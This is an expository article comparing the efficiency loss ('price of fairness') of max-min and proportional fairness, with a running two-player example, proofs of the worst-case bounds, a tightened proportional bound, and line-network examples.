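# The efficiency cost of max-min fairness compared with proportional fairness

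## The two rules and how their cost is measured

Max-min fairness and proportional fairness are two rules for dividing a scarce resource among several parties. Under max-min fairness, the planner raises the share of the worst-off party as far as possible before attending to anyone else. Under proportional fairness, the planner weighs gains and losses as percentages, so a unit counts for more with a party who has less. Philosophers, economists and network engineers arrived at these rules separately, and researchers have since applied them to bandwidth, landing slots and donated organs.

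Either rule can produce a smaller total benefit than the parties could have had. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2024), a manuscript in operations research, uses kidney transplants as an example. In 2021, 43,617 new patients joined the American waiting list, and surgeons performed 25,490 transplants. A planner who wants the most years of healthy life from these organs will give them to the patients who stand to gain most, leaving groups with lower expected gains to wait. Giving those groups a better chance may reduce the total life-years gained. The size of the loss depends on the rule, and max-min fairness is reputed to cause a larger loss than proportional fairness.

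### The planner's problem

The planner faces n players, who may be patients, airlines or users of a network. Each possible decision gives player i a utility uᵢ, a number for how well that player does, such as quality-adjusted life-years for a patient or money for a firm. Each decision thus produces a list of n utilities, and the utility set U contains every list that the planner could bring about. The planner's job is to pick a point in U, whatever is being allocated. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) traces this formulation to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1947.

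The usual measure of efficiency is the total, u₁ + … + uₙ. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that managers already use this measure without naming it. A hospital that maximises the throughput of its operating rooms is maximising a sum over parties, and so is an aviation authority that minimises the dollar cost of delays. The allocation with the largest total, regardless of how that total is divided, is the utilitarian allocation.

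In economics, "efficiency" can also mean Pareto efficiency, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Both fair rules are efficient in this sense, but they reduce the total.

Most of the theory assumes that U is convex and compact. Convexity means that if two points are in the set, so is every point on the straight line between them. The standard justification is that players can use a lottery to choose between two outcomes. In an example from Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a couple who cannot agree on the park or the cinema toss a coin, which gives each of them an expected utility halfway between their utilities from the two outings. Compactness means that the set is bounded and includes its boundary, which guarantees that total utility, or any other continuous function on the set, has a maximum. *Tight Bounds* also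 assumes that the planner can always give a player less utility, which is harmless in most applications.

Comparing outcomes by total percentage change may not identify a best one if the set of possible outcomes isn't convex. Suppose the only two possible outcomes are (3, 1) and (1, 3). Switching from either one to the other lowers one player's payoff by 67% and raises the other's by 200%, so each outcome counts as better than the other. Allowing a fair coin toss between them makes the point (2, 2) available. Moving from there to either original outcome raises one player's payoff by 50% and lowers the other's by 50%, so neither move is a net gain. Goods that can't be split or raffled therefore need separate treatment.

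A small example will serve for everything that follows. Two players share one unit of a resource. Each unit of utility for player 1 uses up three quarters of a unit of the resource; each unit for player 2 uses up a whole one. Neither player can get a utility above 1. The utility set is then

(3/4)u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, with u₁ and u₂ between 0 and 1.

Player 1 needs less of the resource per unit of utility, so the utilitarian planner serves player 1 first, up to the limit of 1. This uses three quarters of the resource and leaves a quarter for player 2. The resulting utilities are (1, 1/4), which total 1.25.

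### Two fair alternatives

Proportional fairness is the rule that maximises log u₁ + … + log uₙ, or, what comes to the same, the product of the utilities. The definition in percentages is easier to interpret. An allocation v is proportionally fair if, for every other allocation u in the set,

(u₁ − v₁)/v₁ + … + (uₙ − vₙ)/vₙ ≤ 0.

In words, no change brings a positive sum of percentage gains and losses.

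The two definitions agree on a convex set. If the percentage changes from v to u sum to more than zero, then v does not maximize the sum of logarithms. Convexity allows a small step from v along the straight line towards u, and the logarithm of each player's utility initially changes at a rate equal to that player's percentage change, so a small enough step raises the sum. Conversely, if the percentage changes sum to zero or less, the sum of logarithms is no greater at u than at v, because log x is never more than x − 1, where x is the ratio of a player's utility at u to that at v.

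In the example, the product u₁u₂ is largest at (2/3, 1/2), where each player gets half of the resource. The percentage test confirms this, because the percentage changes from this point to any other feasible point sum to 2 × [(3/4)u₁ + u₂ − 1], which cannot be positive under the resource limit. For instance, moving to the utilitarian point would give player 1 a 50% gain and player 2 a 50% loss. The total at (2/3, 1/2) is 7/6, or about 1.167.

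Under max-min fairness, the planner first makes the lowest utility as high as possible. Among the allocations that achieve this, the planner then maximizes the second-lowest utility, then the third-lowest, and so on. The literature also calls the rule lexicographic max-min, or leximin, because it compares allocations one utility at a time, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter.

The later steps matter when some players do not compete with the rest. Suppose players 1 and 2 share one unit, and player 3 has a separate unit that no one else can use. The highest common level is 1/2. Stopping there would leave half of player 3's unit unused. The second and third steps give that half to player 3, so the final allocation is (1/2, 1/2, 1).

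The main example has only two players, so the first step determines the whole allocation. Setting both utilities to u on the resource limit gives (3/4)u + u = 1, so each player gets a utility of 4/7. Player 2 now takes four sevenths of the resource, because each unit of player 2's utility uses more of it. The total utility is 8/7, or about 1.143. This allocation fails the percentage test, since moving to (2/3, 1/2) would raise player 1's utility by about 16.7% and lower player 2's by only 12.5%.

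The price of fairness, a term that the same three authors, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, coined in 2011, expresses the loss as a share of what was available:

price of fairness = 1 − (total under the fair rule) / (utilitarian total).

A price of zero means that the fair allocation has the largest possible total, and a price of 50% means that it has half that total. The figures for the example follow.

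| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1/4 | 1.250 | 0 |
| Proportional fairness | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1.167 | 6.7% |
| Max-min fairness | 4/7 | 4/7 | 1.143 | 8.6% |

Fairness need not reduce the total gain when players can pass money to one another and value it equally, because a planner can collect the largest total and then split it evenly. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) treats this case at the end. The set of possible gains becomes a right triangle with two equal sides, and both bargainers receive the same profit. Max-min fairness gives the same answer there, with no loss in the total. A loss can arise when such payments are impossible, as in medicine, where one patient cannot compensate another by handing over life-years.

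### Where the rules come from

Nash asked what two rational people of equal bargaining skill should expect from a deal when either can refuse it and receive a fixed fallback outcome. He was not concerned with planners or with fairness in a welfare sense. He set each person's utility from the fallback at zero and proved that a deal meeting a few conditions must maximise the product of their gains. Proportional fairness extends this solution to any number of players.

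The paper's barter example illustrates the rule. Bill and Jack each own a few small things and have no money. In the solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, which leaves Bill better off by 12 and Jack by 5. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the total would be 18 instead of 17, because the ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. But giving Jack the ball reduces Bill's gain by about 14% and raises Jack's by 25%, so Jack gets it under the rule. Comparing totals assumes that one unit of Bill's utility is worth the same as one unit of Jack's, which Nash did not assume. Rescaling either person's utility changes the total, and therefore the price of fairness, but leaves Nash's solution the same.

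The name "proportional fairness" is much more recent. *Tight Bounds* credits it to Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), who studied how fast computers should send data over shared links in *Rate control in communication networks*. In the simplest rate-control schemes, a sender raises its rate in steady increments and cuts it by a fraction when the network signals congestion. Kelly and colleagues generalised such schemes to large networks and proved that the rates settle at an optimum that meets the proportional fairness criterion, without a central planner having to compute it.

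Max-min fairness has a philosophical ancestor and a game-theoretic one. The philosophical one is John Rawls's difference principle, published in 1971, which holds that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) also states a "lexical" version that starts with the worst-off position, then moves to the second worst-off and so on, exactly as in the procedure above, but he remarks that real cases would seldom call for it. The label "Rawlsian" needs some care, because Rawls meant the principle for the basic institutions of a society and judged how people fare by an index of basic goods such as income and authority. He also explicitly set aside the case of someone handing out commodities to known individuals, which is close to what a planner with a list of patients does.

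In game theory, max-min fairness derives from an alternative to Nash's solution. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced one of Nash's conditions and obtained a different unique solution for two players. Their solution gives both players the same fraction of the highest utility each could get in any feasible allocation, and makes that fraction as large as possible. With three or more players, equal fractions can leave something unused, as with player 3 above. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, extended the solution to any number of players by adding the lexicographic steps.

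Two versions of max-min fairness are in use. Raw max-min applies the procedure to utilities as they are measured, so it evens out life-years or dollars as far as it can. Normalised max-min first divides each player's utility by that player's best outcome, and this version descends from Kalai and Smorodinsky. In the running example both players have a best outcome of 1, so the two versions are the same.

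### The axiom that separates them

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions share most of their axioms. Both choose an outcome that no feasible alternative improves on for every player, treat players equally when the problem is symmetric, and do not depend on the units used to measure each player's utility. In *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, Rachmilevitch calls two-player solutions with these properties standard. Among them, only Nash's satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies individual monotonicity, so no standard solution has both properties.

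Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the choice to stay the same when only other outcomes become unavailable. In the running example, lowering player 1's limit from 1 to 2/3 leaves both Nash's point (2/3, 1/2) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky point (4/7, 4/7) feasible. Nash's choice stays the same, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (4/9, 2/3) because it gives each player the same fraction of their maximum, and player 1's maximum is now lower. Raw max-min stays at (4/7, 4/7). It satisfies independence, as Rachmilevitch notes of its two-player form, but it depends on the units.

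Nash defended the axiom by arguing that two people who would settle on a certain bargain should be willing to agree not to consider some of the others. Kıbrıs reports that whether those other bargains are irrelevant has been controversial ever since, and that this controversy motivated the rival solution.

Individual monotonicity requires that player 2 not end up worse off when the feasible set grows so that player 1's best outcome stays the same and player 2 can have at least as much as before at every level of player 1's utility. Nash's solution violates this condition. If we add a second limit to the example, u₁ + (3/4)u₂ ≤ 1, the set becomes symmetric and both solutions choose (4/7, 4/7). This point also has the largest total, so fairness does not reduce the total. Removing the second limit leaves player 1's maximum at 1 and makes more available to player 2 wherever player 1 has more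 than 4/7. Player 2 nevertheless drops from 4/7 to 1/2 under Nash's solution, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stays at (4/7, 4/7).

Player 2 loses from an improvement that appeared to favour player 2, but the same step raises the total from 1.143 to 1.167. In the new outcomes, player 1 gains more than player 2 gives up, and proportional fairness makes some use of them while max-min fairness makes none. In this example, at least, the property that critics hold against Nash's solution and its smaller efficiency loss both arise because it accepts a loss to player 2 in exchange for a larger gain to player 1.

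### What "costs more" can mean

In the running example, max-min fairness has a higher efficiency cost than proportional fairness (8.6% against 6.7%). The claim that its cost is higher in general could mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

One way to compare the rules is by their worst cases. For a class of problems, such as all those with two players and equal best outcomes, we find the highest price of fairness each rule can reach and compare the two maximums. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* puts the maximum for proportional fairness in this class at 6.7%, so the running example is close to the worst case for that rule. However, the two rules may reach their maximums on different problems, so this comparison may not show how they differ on the same problem.

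A much stronger claim is that max-min fairness costs at least as much as proportional fairness in every problem, when both rules are applied to the same utility set. If this holds throughout a class of problems, the ceiling for max-min fairness must be at least as high as the ceiling for proportional fairness. But a higher ceiling doesn't imply the stronger claim, which a single counterexample would disprove.

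The remaining claim is about typical problems, the ones that airlines, hospitals and networks have. Testing it takes a collection of real or realistic cases, because no theorem about ceilings can settle it, and the answer may change with the collection. *Tight Bounds* cites a 2022 model of the American heart transplant system, by Hasankhani and Khademi, in which proportional fairness lost less efficiency than max-min fairness, and describes the finding as consistent with known theoretical results. If those results are worst-case ceilings, the opposite finding would also have been consistent with them.

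## The largest possible loss when all players have equal best outcomes

In *The Price of Fairness* (2011), Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis proved an upper bound on the price of fairness for each of the two rules. Each bound depends only on n, the number of players. The bounds hold whenever the utility set is convex and compact and the highest utility a player could get in any feasible allocation is the same for all players.

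- The price of proportional fairness is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n.
- The price of max-min fairness is at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

Subtracting a ceiling from 1 gives the share of the utilitarian total that the rule is certain to keep.

| Players | Largest loss, proportional | Largest loss, max-min | Guaranteed share, proportional | Guaranteed share, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% | 91.4% | 88.9% |
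| 3 | 17.9% | 25.0% | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 36.0% | 75.0% | 64.0% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% | 69.4% | 55.6% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 96.1% | 19.0% | 3.9% |

The largest possible losses under the two rules are fairly close when there are only a few players. They move apart as the number of players, n, grows, because the guaranteed share of the maximum total utility falls roughly as 2/√n under proportional fairness and as 4/n under max-min fairness. Quadrupling a large number of players therefore cuts the guaranteed share to about half under proportional fairness and about a quarter under max-min fairness.

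A cruder argument provides a baseline for judging these results. Both rules give every player at least 1/n of the best outcome, as the proofs below show, and the utilitarian total is at most n times the best outcome. So neither rule can lose more than 1 − 1/n of the total, which is 50% for two players and 99% for a hundred. The theorem lowers this bound substantially for two players, but only to 96.1% for a hundred players under max-min fairness. Since the 96.1% bound is tight, max-min fairness can lose almost as much as the cruder argument allows.

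### What the assumptions allow

Equal best outcomes are a natural assumption when utilities only record each player's preferences. As *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* explains, the planner can then choose units that make every player's best outcome 1. The planner can't do this when utilities are measured in life-years or dollars, so those cases need separate bounds. When best outcomes are equal, raw max-min and normalised max-min are the same rule, so the theorem applies to both.

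The utility set can be convex without a lottery. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that it is convex whenever the resources are divisible, each player cares only about their own share, and extra resources never bring increasing returns. In their example, two players divide one unit each of two resources, and a player's utility is the square root of the total amount received. The possible pairs of utilities fill a quarter of a disc, u₁² + u₂² ≤ 2. Each player's best outcome is √2, and the utilitarian planner and both fair planners all choose (1, 1). The theorem gives only an upper bound on the loss, and in this example fairness does not reduce the total at all.

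If the set of achievable utilities is not convex, the loss can be arbitrarily close to 100%, even with two players. Suppose a planner can either give the whole resource to one player, who then has a utility of 1 while the other has 0, or split it, which gives each a utility of 0.01. Max-min fairness requires the split, and so does maximising the product of utilities. The total falls from 1 to 0.02, a loss of 98%, and a less productive split would increase the loss further. If the planner may toss a coin for the whole resource, each player has an expected utility of 1/2 and the loss disappears.

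### The proof for proportional fairness

We can divide all utilities by the players' shared best outcome, so that every best outcome is 1. This changes no ratio of totals, so the price of fairness stays the same. We again assume that the planner can always give a player less.

Let v be the proportionally fair allocation. By the percentage test, the relative changes (uⱼ − vⱼ)/vⱼ sum to zero or less for every feasible u. Each of these terms equals uⱼ/vⱼ − 1. Moving the n ones to the other side and dividing by n turns the test into a budget:

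c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ ≤ 1, where cⱼ = 1/(n vⱼ).

Every feasible allocation satisfies this inequality, and v satisfies it with equality. The equation c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ = 1 describes a supporting hyperplane (a line when there are two players), which touches the utility set at v and has the whole set on one side. We can also read the inequality as a budget constraint, in which a unit of player j's utility costs cⱼ and the planner has 1 to spend. At v, cⱼvⱼ = 1/n for every player j, so each player receives 1/n of the budget.

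In the running example, v is (2/3, 1/2), so the costs are 3/4 and 1. The budget is the resource limit that defined the problem.

Each cost cⱼ lies between 1/n and 1. It is at least 1/n because no player's utility exceeds 1. The upper limit comes from a move from v to player j's best outcome. The other players can each lose at most everything, so their percentage losses total at most n − 1 (counting 100% as 1). Under the test, player j's percentage gain, 1/vⱼ − 1, cannot exceed n − 1. Every player therefore gets at least 1/n of their best outcome under proportional fairness, which means cⱼ is at most 1.

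Next we need an upper bound on the utilitarian total. The true utility set may have a complicated shape, but it fits inside the set of all allocations that respect the budget and give nobody more than 1, so the largest total in this bigger set is at least as large as the utilitarian total. Finding that largest total is a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable load and may take part of an item. All units of utility count equally, so the solution is to serve the player with the lowest cost up to the limit of 1, then the player with the next lowest cost, and so on until the budget runs out, possibly partway through a player. If s is the number of players served, counting a partly served player as a fraction, then the utilitarian total is at most s. In the running example, the planner gives player 1 a utility of 1 and player 2 a utility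 of 0.25, so s = 1.25.

The remaining step is to show that total utility under proportional fairness cannot be too low when s is large. The served players use a budget of 1 to produce s units of utility, so their average cost per unit is 1/s. If they all had this cost, each would get s/n at the fair point, and together they would contribute s × s/n = s²/n to the fair total. Unequal costs with the same average can only increase that contribution, because fair utilities are proportional to the reciprocals of the costs, and an average of reciprocals is never below the reciprocal of the average. Bertsimas and colleagues prove this step by solving a small optimisation problem, while *Tight Bounds* derives it in one line from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

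The remaining n − s players, again counting fractions, have costs of at most 1 and so get at least 1/n each. Adding the two parts gives

fair total ≥ (s² + n − s)/n.

Dividing by s gives the smallest share of the utilitarian total that can survive:

share kept ≥ s/n + 1/s − 1/n.

The last step is to find the value of s that minimizes the right-hand side. When s is large, the term s/n is large, because many players can be served with little of the resource and proportional fairness already gives them a lot. When s is small, the term 1/s is large, because the utilitarian total is low and there is little to lose. The two terms are equal at s = √n, where the share is (2√n − 1)/n, the theorem's bound.

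In the worst case with 100 players, fully serving each of ten players takes a tenth of the budget, while fully serving any one of the other 90 takes all of it. A utilitarian planner fully serves the ten, for a total utility of 10. Proportional fairness gives every player a hundredth of the budget, which yields a utility of 0.1 for each of the ten and 0.01 for each of the 90. The total is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, or 19% of the utilitarian total.

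### The proof for max-min fairness

The argument for max-min fairness is similar. Let h be the highest utility that all players can reach at the same time. It is at least 1/n, because a lottery can give each player a 1/n chance of their best outcome. Max-min fairness gives every player h in the first step, and later steps can only add to this, so the total utility is at least nh.

The point (h, …, h) lies on the boundary of the utility set, since otherwise everyone could have slightly more. A standard theorem about convex sets then guarantees that some supporting hyperplane touches the set there. None of its coefficients can be negative. If player j's coefficient were negative, the planner could lower player j's utility, which is always feasible, and land on the wrong side of the hyperplane. We can therefore scale the coefficients to sum to 1 and again read them as costs:

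w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ ≤ h, where w₁ + … + wₙ = 1.

Here the budget is h. Each player can reach a utility of 1 when everyone else has zero, so no single cost exceeds h.

The knapsack calculation is the same as before. The utilitarian planner serves the cheapest players until the budget is gone, and s is again the number served. All n players together have costs of 1, and the served ones account for h of this. The unserved players must account for the other 1 − h. None of them costs more than h, so there must be at least (1 − h)/h of them, and therefore

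s ≤ n + 1 − 1/h.

The share kept is at least nh divided by this limit on s. It is smallest when h = 2/(n + 1), where the limit on s is (n + 1)/2 and the share is 4n/(n + 1)².

In the running example, h is 4/7 and the costs are 3/7 and 4/7. The limit on s is 3 − 7/4 = 1.25, which equals the utilitarian total, so the inequality holds with equality. The example's loss is below the 11.1% maximum only because its common level is 4/7 rather than 2/3, the worst possible value for two players.

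### Where the two proofs part

In the proof for proportional fairness, the fair point v determines how much of the budget each unit of a player's utility uses. Everyone receives an equal share of the budget, so players whose utility uses little of it per unit have high utility at v. If a utilitarian planner could obtain a lot of utility by serving many such players, they are already doing well under the fair rule.

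No such link exists under max-min fairness. Every player gets h, regardless of how many resources each unit of their utility requires, and the proof uses only the sum of these requirements across the served players. Serving them could become far more productive without changing the fair total.

In their worst cases, the two fair rules produce almost the same total, just under 2. With 100 players, it is 1.9 for proportional fairness and 1.98 for max-min fairness. The largest possible losses differ because these totals are compared with different utilitarian totals. Proportional fairness can produce a total this low only when the utilitarian planner would serve about √n players, so its total is compared with 10. Max-min fairness can do so when the utilitarian planner would serve half of the players, so its total is compared with 50.5.

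The inequalities in the two proofs also give a guaranteed share for any utilitarian total T. It is T/n + 1/T − 1/n under proportional fairness and n/[T(n + 1 − T)] under max-min fairness. For 100 players, the guaranteed shares are as follows:

| Utilitarian total | Guaranteed share, proportional | Guaranteed share, max-min |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 19% | 11% |
| 50.5 | 51% | 3.9% |
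| 90 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

The contrast is clearest in the row for a total of 90, where the utilitarian planner could give 90 of the 100 players their best outcome. Proportional fairness keeps at least nine tenths of that total, but under max-min fairness, ten players who take a lot of resources to serve may be enough to hold everyone to 1/11 of their best outcome.

The proportional guarantee is at least as high as the max-min guarantee at every value of T. Cross-multiplying reduces the comparison to (T − 1)²(n − T) ≥ 0, which always holds because T lies between 1 and n. This result is slightly stronger than the ordering of the two overall ceilings, though it still compares worst cases. Bertsimas and colleagues later found a single formula that covers a family of rules and gives both ceilings as special cases.

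### Removing the slack from the proportional bound

The max-min ceiling is tight for every number of players. The 2011 ceiling for proportional fairness is tight only when √n is a whole number, and for two players the true maximum is noticeably lower. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* finds it to be (2 − √3)/4, or 6.7%, where the earlier theorem allowed 8.6%. (The max-min price in the running example also rounds to 8.6%, but that is a coincidence.)

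The 2011 bound is loose because the utilitarian planner serves one player only in part. To reach the bound with two players, s would have to be √2 (about 1.41), so the planner would serve player 1 fully and player 2 at 41%. For the fair total to be as low as the proof allows, each unit of served utility must have weight 1/√2 and each unit of unserved utility must have weight 1. Player 2 falls into both groups and would need two different weights. The proof doesn't rule this out because it bounds the two groups separately.

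*Tight Bounds* formulates the search for the worst case as an optimisation problem in which each player has two costs, one for the served part and one for the unserved part, and the two must be equal. Keeping this constraint gives the true maximum and dropping it gives the 2011 bound, so the omission accounts for the entire gap between them.

In the running example, where s = 1.25, the inequality in the proof gives a fair total of at least 1.156, while the actual fair total is 1.167. The two differ because the proof treats the costs of the served utility as equal, when they are 3/4 for player 1 and 1 for the quarter of player 2's utility that is served.

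In the corrected worst case for three or more players, the utilitarian planner serves a whole number m of players in full, each using 1/m of the resource, and serves nobody in part. The share kept is then (m − 1)/n + 1/m, the same expression as in the proof with m in place of s. The worst m is √n if that is a whole number, and otherwise one of the whole numbers on either side of it. For both three and five players m is 2, and the ceiling on the loss falls from 17.9% to 16.7% for three players and from 30.6% to 30% for five. The ceiling does not change for 4, 9 or 100 players.

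The worst case for two players is an exception to this form. Serving exactly one player, or both, would give a loss of zero, so the worst case involves partial service. It occurs when player 2 has a cost of 1 and player 1 has a cost of √3 − 1, or about 0.73. The running example has nearly the same costs, 1 and 0.75, so its proportional price of 6.67% is close to the maximum of 6.70%.

As a share of the old ceiling, the correction peaks when n is a product of two neighbouring whole numbers, such as 2, 6 or 12. It is 22% for two players, but about 5% for six and 1% for twelve. The correction slightly widens the gap between the two rules' ceilings but doesn't change the general picture. Proportional fairness guarantees at least half of the utilitarian total with up to 12 players, and max-min fairness does so with up to five.

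### Networks that reach the ceilings

To show that the ceilings are attainable, Bertsimas and colleagues use a standard model of a communication network. Several links form a line, and each can carry one unit of data per second. Each link has one short flow that uses only that link, and several long flows run the length of the line, using capacity on every link. The flows are the players, and a flow's utility is its transmission rate. Any flow could have a rate of 1 if all the others stopped, so the players' best outcomes are equal.

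Suppose there are k links, with one short flow on each, and L long flows, so n = k + L. The utilitarian planner gives the long flows no rate, because each unit given to a long flow takes a unit from the short flow on every link. The short flows all run at full rate, and the total is k.

Under max-min fairness, all flows have the same rate. Each link carries one short flow and L long ones, so the common rate is 1/(L + 1).

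Under proportional fairness, a long flow gets 1/n and a short flow gets k/n, which exactly fills each link. This allocation passes the percentage test. The percentage changes from it to any other allocation sum to (n/k) × (that allocation's total load on the links) − n, which cannot be positive because the total load cannot exceed k. A long flow gets 1/k of a short flow's rate because it uses k times as much capacity per unit of rate.

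On a line of k links, max-min fairness reaches its ceiling with k − 1 long flows, which makes n = 2k − 1. Proportional fairness reaches its ceiling with k² − k long flows, which makes n = k². With nine players, the first network is a line of five links with four long flows, and the second is a line of three links with six long flows. Bertsimas and colleagues compute the price of only one rule on each type of network, so running both rules on both networks gives a fuller comparison.

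| Network | Rule | Short flow | Long flow | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 short, 4 long | Utilitarian | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 short, 4 long | Proportional | 5/9 | 1/9 | 3.22 | 35.6% |
| 5 short, 4 long | Max-min | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1.80 | 64.0% |
| 3 short, 6 long | Utilitarian | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 short, 6 long | Proportional | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1.67 | 44.4% |
| 3 short, 6 long | Max-min | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1.29 | 57.1% |

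For nine players, the largest possible loss is 44.4% under proportional fairness and 64% under max-min fairness, a difference of about 20 percentage points. The actual losses differ by 28 points on the five-link line and 13 points on the three-link line. The gap is smaller on the three-link line because it has two more long flows and two fewer short ones, which raises the loss under proportional fairness and lowers it under max-min fairness.

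A line network of the max-min type always has an odd number of flows. For even n, Bertsimas and colleagues give a different problem, in which all players share a budget of 1 and no utility can exceed 1. Half the players need 1/n of the budget per unit of utility, and the other half need the whole budget. Max-min fairness gives everyone a utility of 2/(n + 1), and its loss reaches the upper bound. Proportional fairness gives every player 1/n of the budget. The first half then get their full utility of 1 and the second half get 1/n each, for a total of (n + 1)/2, which is also the utilitarian total.

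On this problem, proportional fairness loses no efficiency. Max-min fairness loses 96.1% with 100 players, because the 50 players who need more of the budget per unit of utility take up 99% of it when everyone must have the same utility.

### Different worst cases for different rules

For two players, the same construction gives the constraint (1/2)u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, with both utilities between 0 and 1. The proportionally fair point is (1, 1/2), with a total utility of 1.5, which is the largest possible. The max-min point is (2/3, 2/3), with a total of about 1.33. Max-min fairness therefore loses 11.1% of the largest possible total, the most it can lose with two players whose best outcomes are equal, while proportional fairness loses nothing.

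Among two-player problems with equal best outcomes, this small problem also puts the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, the two-player forms of proportional and max-min fairness, as far apart as possible. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, found this maximum distance to be √5/6, or about 0.37. One player has a large advantage in the problem. In Steinerberger's reading, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution ignores that advantage and the Nash solution perhaps gives it too much weight.

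A fair allocation can be far from the utilitarian one even when the price of fairness is low. In another of Steinerberger's examples, the only possible allocations are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, ε) with ε very small, and mixtures of these. The utilitarian planner chooses (1, ε), which gives player 2 almost nothing, while both fair rules choose a point close to (1/2, 1/2). With ε = 0.01, each fair rule loses only about 0.5% of the total utility.

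Proportional fairness has its largest two-player loss when the costs are √3 − 1 and 1. The efficiency loss on that problem is 6.7% under proportional fairness and 8.9% under max-min fairness, a gap of 2.2 percentage points. On the problem where max-min fairness does worst, the gap is 11.1 points. Neither gap equals the 4.4-point difference between the two rules' maximum losses.

Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that proportional fairness is "a substantially cheaper notion" than max-min fairness. This is true of the largest possible losses, which differ greatly when there are many players. But the theorem also allows a nine-player problem in which proportional fairness loses 40% and max-min fairness loses 10%, since both figures are below their maximums. Max-min fairness loses more on all the lopsided problems above, but those were constructed to make one rule lose as much as possible. With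 as few as three players, proportional fairness can lose more.

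## Why max-min gives up more of the total

A planner who leaves the utilitarian allocation takes utility from some players and gives others at most the same amount. The drop in total utility depends on the rate of exchange, which is the utility recipients gain for each unit the others give up. At a rate of 1/10, for example, the total falls by nine tenths of the amount taken. Max-min fairness usually loses more of the total than proportional fairness, mainly because proportional fairness sets a minimum rate for each transfer and max-min fairness does not.

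### The worst rate that each rule allows

In the running example, lowering player 1's utility by one unit frees three quarters of a unit of the resource, which player 2 can turn into three quarters of a unit of utility. The rate is therefore 3/4, so each unit of utility taken from player 1 lowers the total by 1/4.

Suppose the planner starts at the utilitarian point (1, 1/4) and moves utility to player 2 in small steps. Under proportional fairness, a step is worthwhile if player 2's percentage gain exceeds player 1's percentage loss, which is true while u₂/u₁ is below 3/4. That ratio starts at 1/4 and reaches 3/4 at (2/3, 1/2), where the planner stops. By then, player 1 has given up 1/3 and the total has fallen by 1/12. Under max-min fairness, the planner continues until both players have 4/7. By then, player 1 has given up 3/7 and the total has fallen by 3/28.

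More generally, a small transfer from a richer player to a poorer one passes the percentage test if the rate is higher than the poorer player's utility divided by the richer player's. If the poorer player has half as much, each unit taken must deliver more than half a unit, and if they have a tenth as much, it must deliver more than a tenth. Under max-min fairness, any positive rate is enough until the poorer player has caught up.

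With two players and equal best outcomes, this difference can't reduce the total by much. With a general rate r in place of the example's 3/4, the utilitarian point is (1, 1 − r). If r is 1/2 or less, proportional fairness makes no transfer, because player 2 already has at least the fraction r of player 1's utility. Max-min fairness still equalises the two, but when r is very low, their utilities are already nearly equal. At r = 0.1, player 2 starts with 0.9, and max-min fairness loses only 4.3% of the total. When r is close to 1, the planner has more to transfer but loses little on each unit. The loss is largest at r = 1/2, where it reaches 11.1%, the maximum the 2011 theorem allows.

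Larger losses need more players, since one player's gain can then come at the expense of many others at once.

### One long flow across many links

The line network from the previous section shows this most clearly when one long flow crosses all L links and each link also carries one short flow. Massoulié and Roberts (2000) worked out the allocations for this case in *Bandwidth sharing and admission control for elastic traffic*.

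Let x be the long flow's rate. Each short flow can use the remaining 1 − x on its link, so the total is

x + L(1 − x) = L − (L − 1)x.

Each unit of rate given to the long flow takes one unit from each of the L short flows, so the long flow gains 1/L of a unit for every unit the short flows lose in total. The utilitarian planner sets the long flow's rate x to 0, for a total of L.

Under proportional fairness, the planner raises x until the long flow's percentage gain from a small increase equals the sum of the short flows' percentage losses. This happens when 1/x = L/(1 − x), which gives x = 1/(L + 1) and a total of (L² + 1)/(L + 1). Under max-min fairness, the planner raises x until all flows have the same rate, 1/2, which gives a total of (L + 1)/2.

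| Links | Utilitarian total | Proportional total | Max-min total | Proportional price | Max-min price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.50 | 2 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 4.33 | 3 | 13.3% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.18 | 5.5 | 8.2% | 45.0% |
| 100 | 100 | 99.02 | 50.5 | 1.0% | 49.5% |

With two links there are three players, and both prices are the highest possible for three players with equal best outcomes. For proportional fairness, that maximum is the corrected bound of 16.7%, slightly below the 17.9% bound in the 2011 theorem. Beyond three links, the proportional price falls toward 0 as L grows, while the max-min price rises toward one half.

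Max-min fairness gives up more of the total because it gives the long flow a rate of 1/2 however many flows it displaces. The total rate therefore falls short of the utilitarian total by (L − 1)/2, which grows with the length of the line. Under proportional fairness, the long flow's share shrinks as it displaces more flows, so the shortfall is only (L − 1)/(L + 1). This stays below one unit of rate however long the line is, while the utilitarian total keeps growing.

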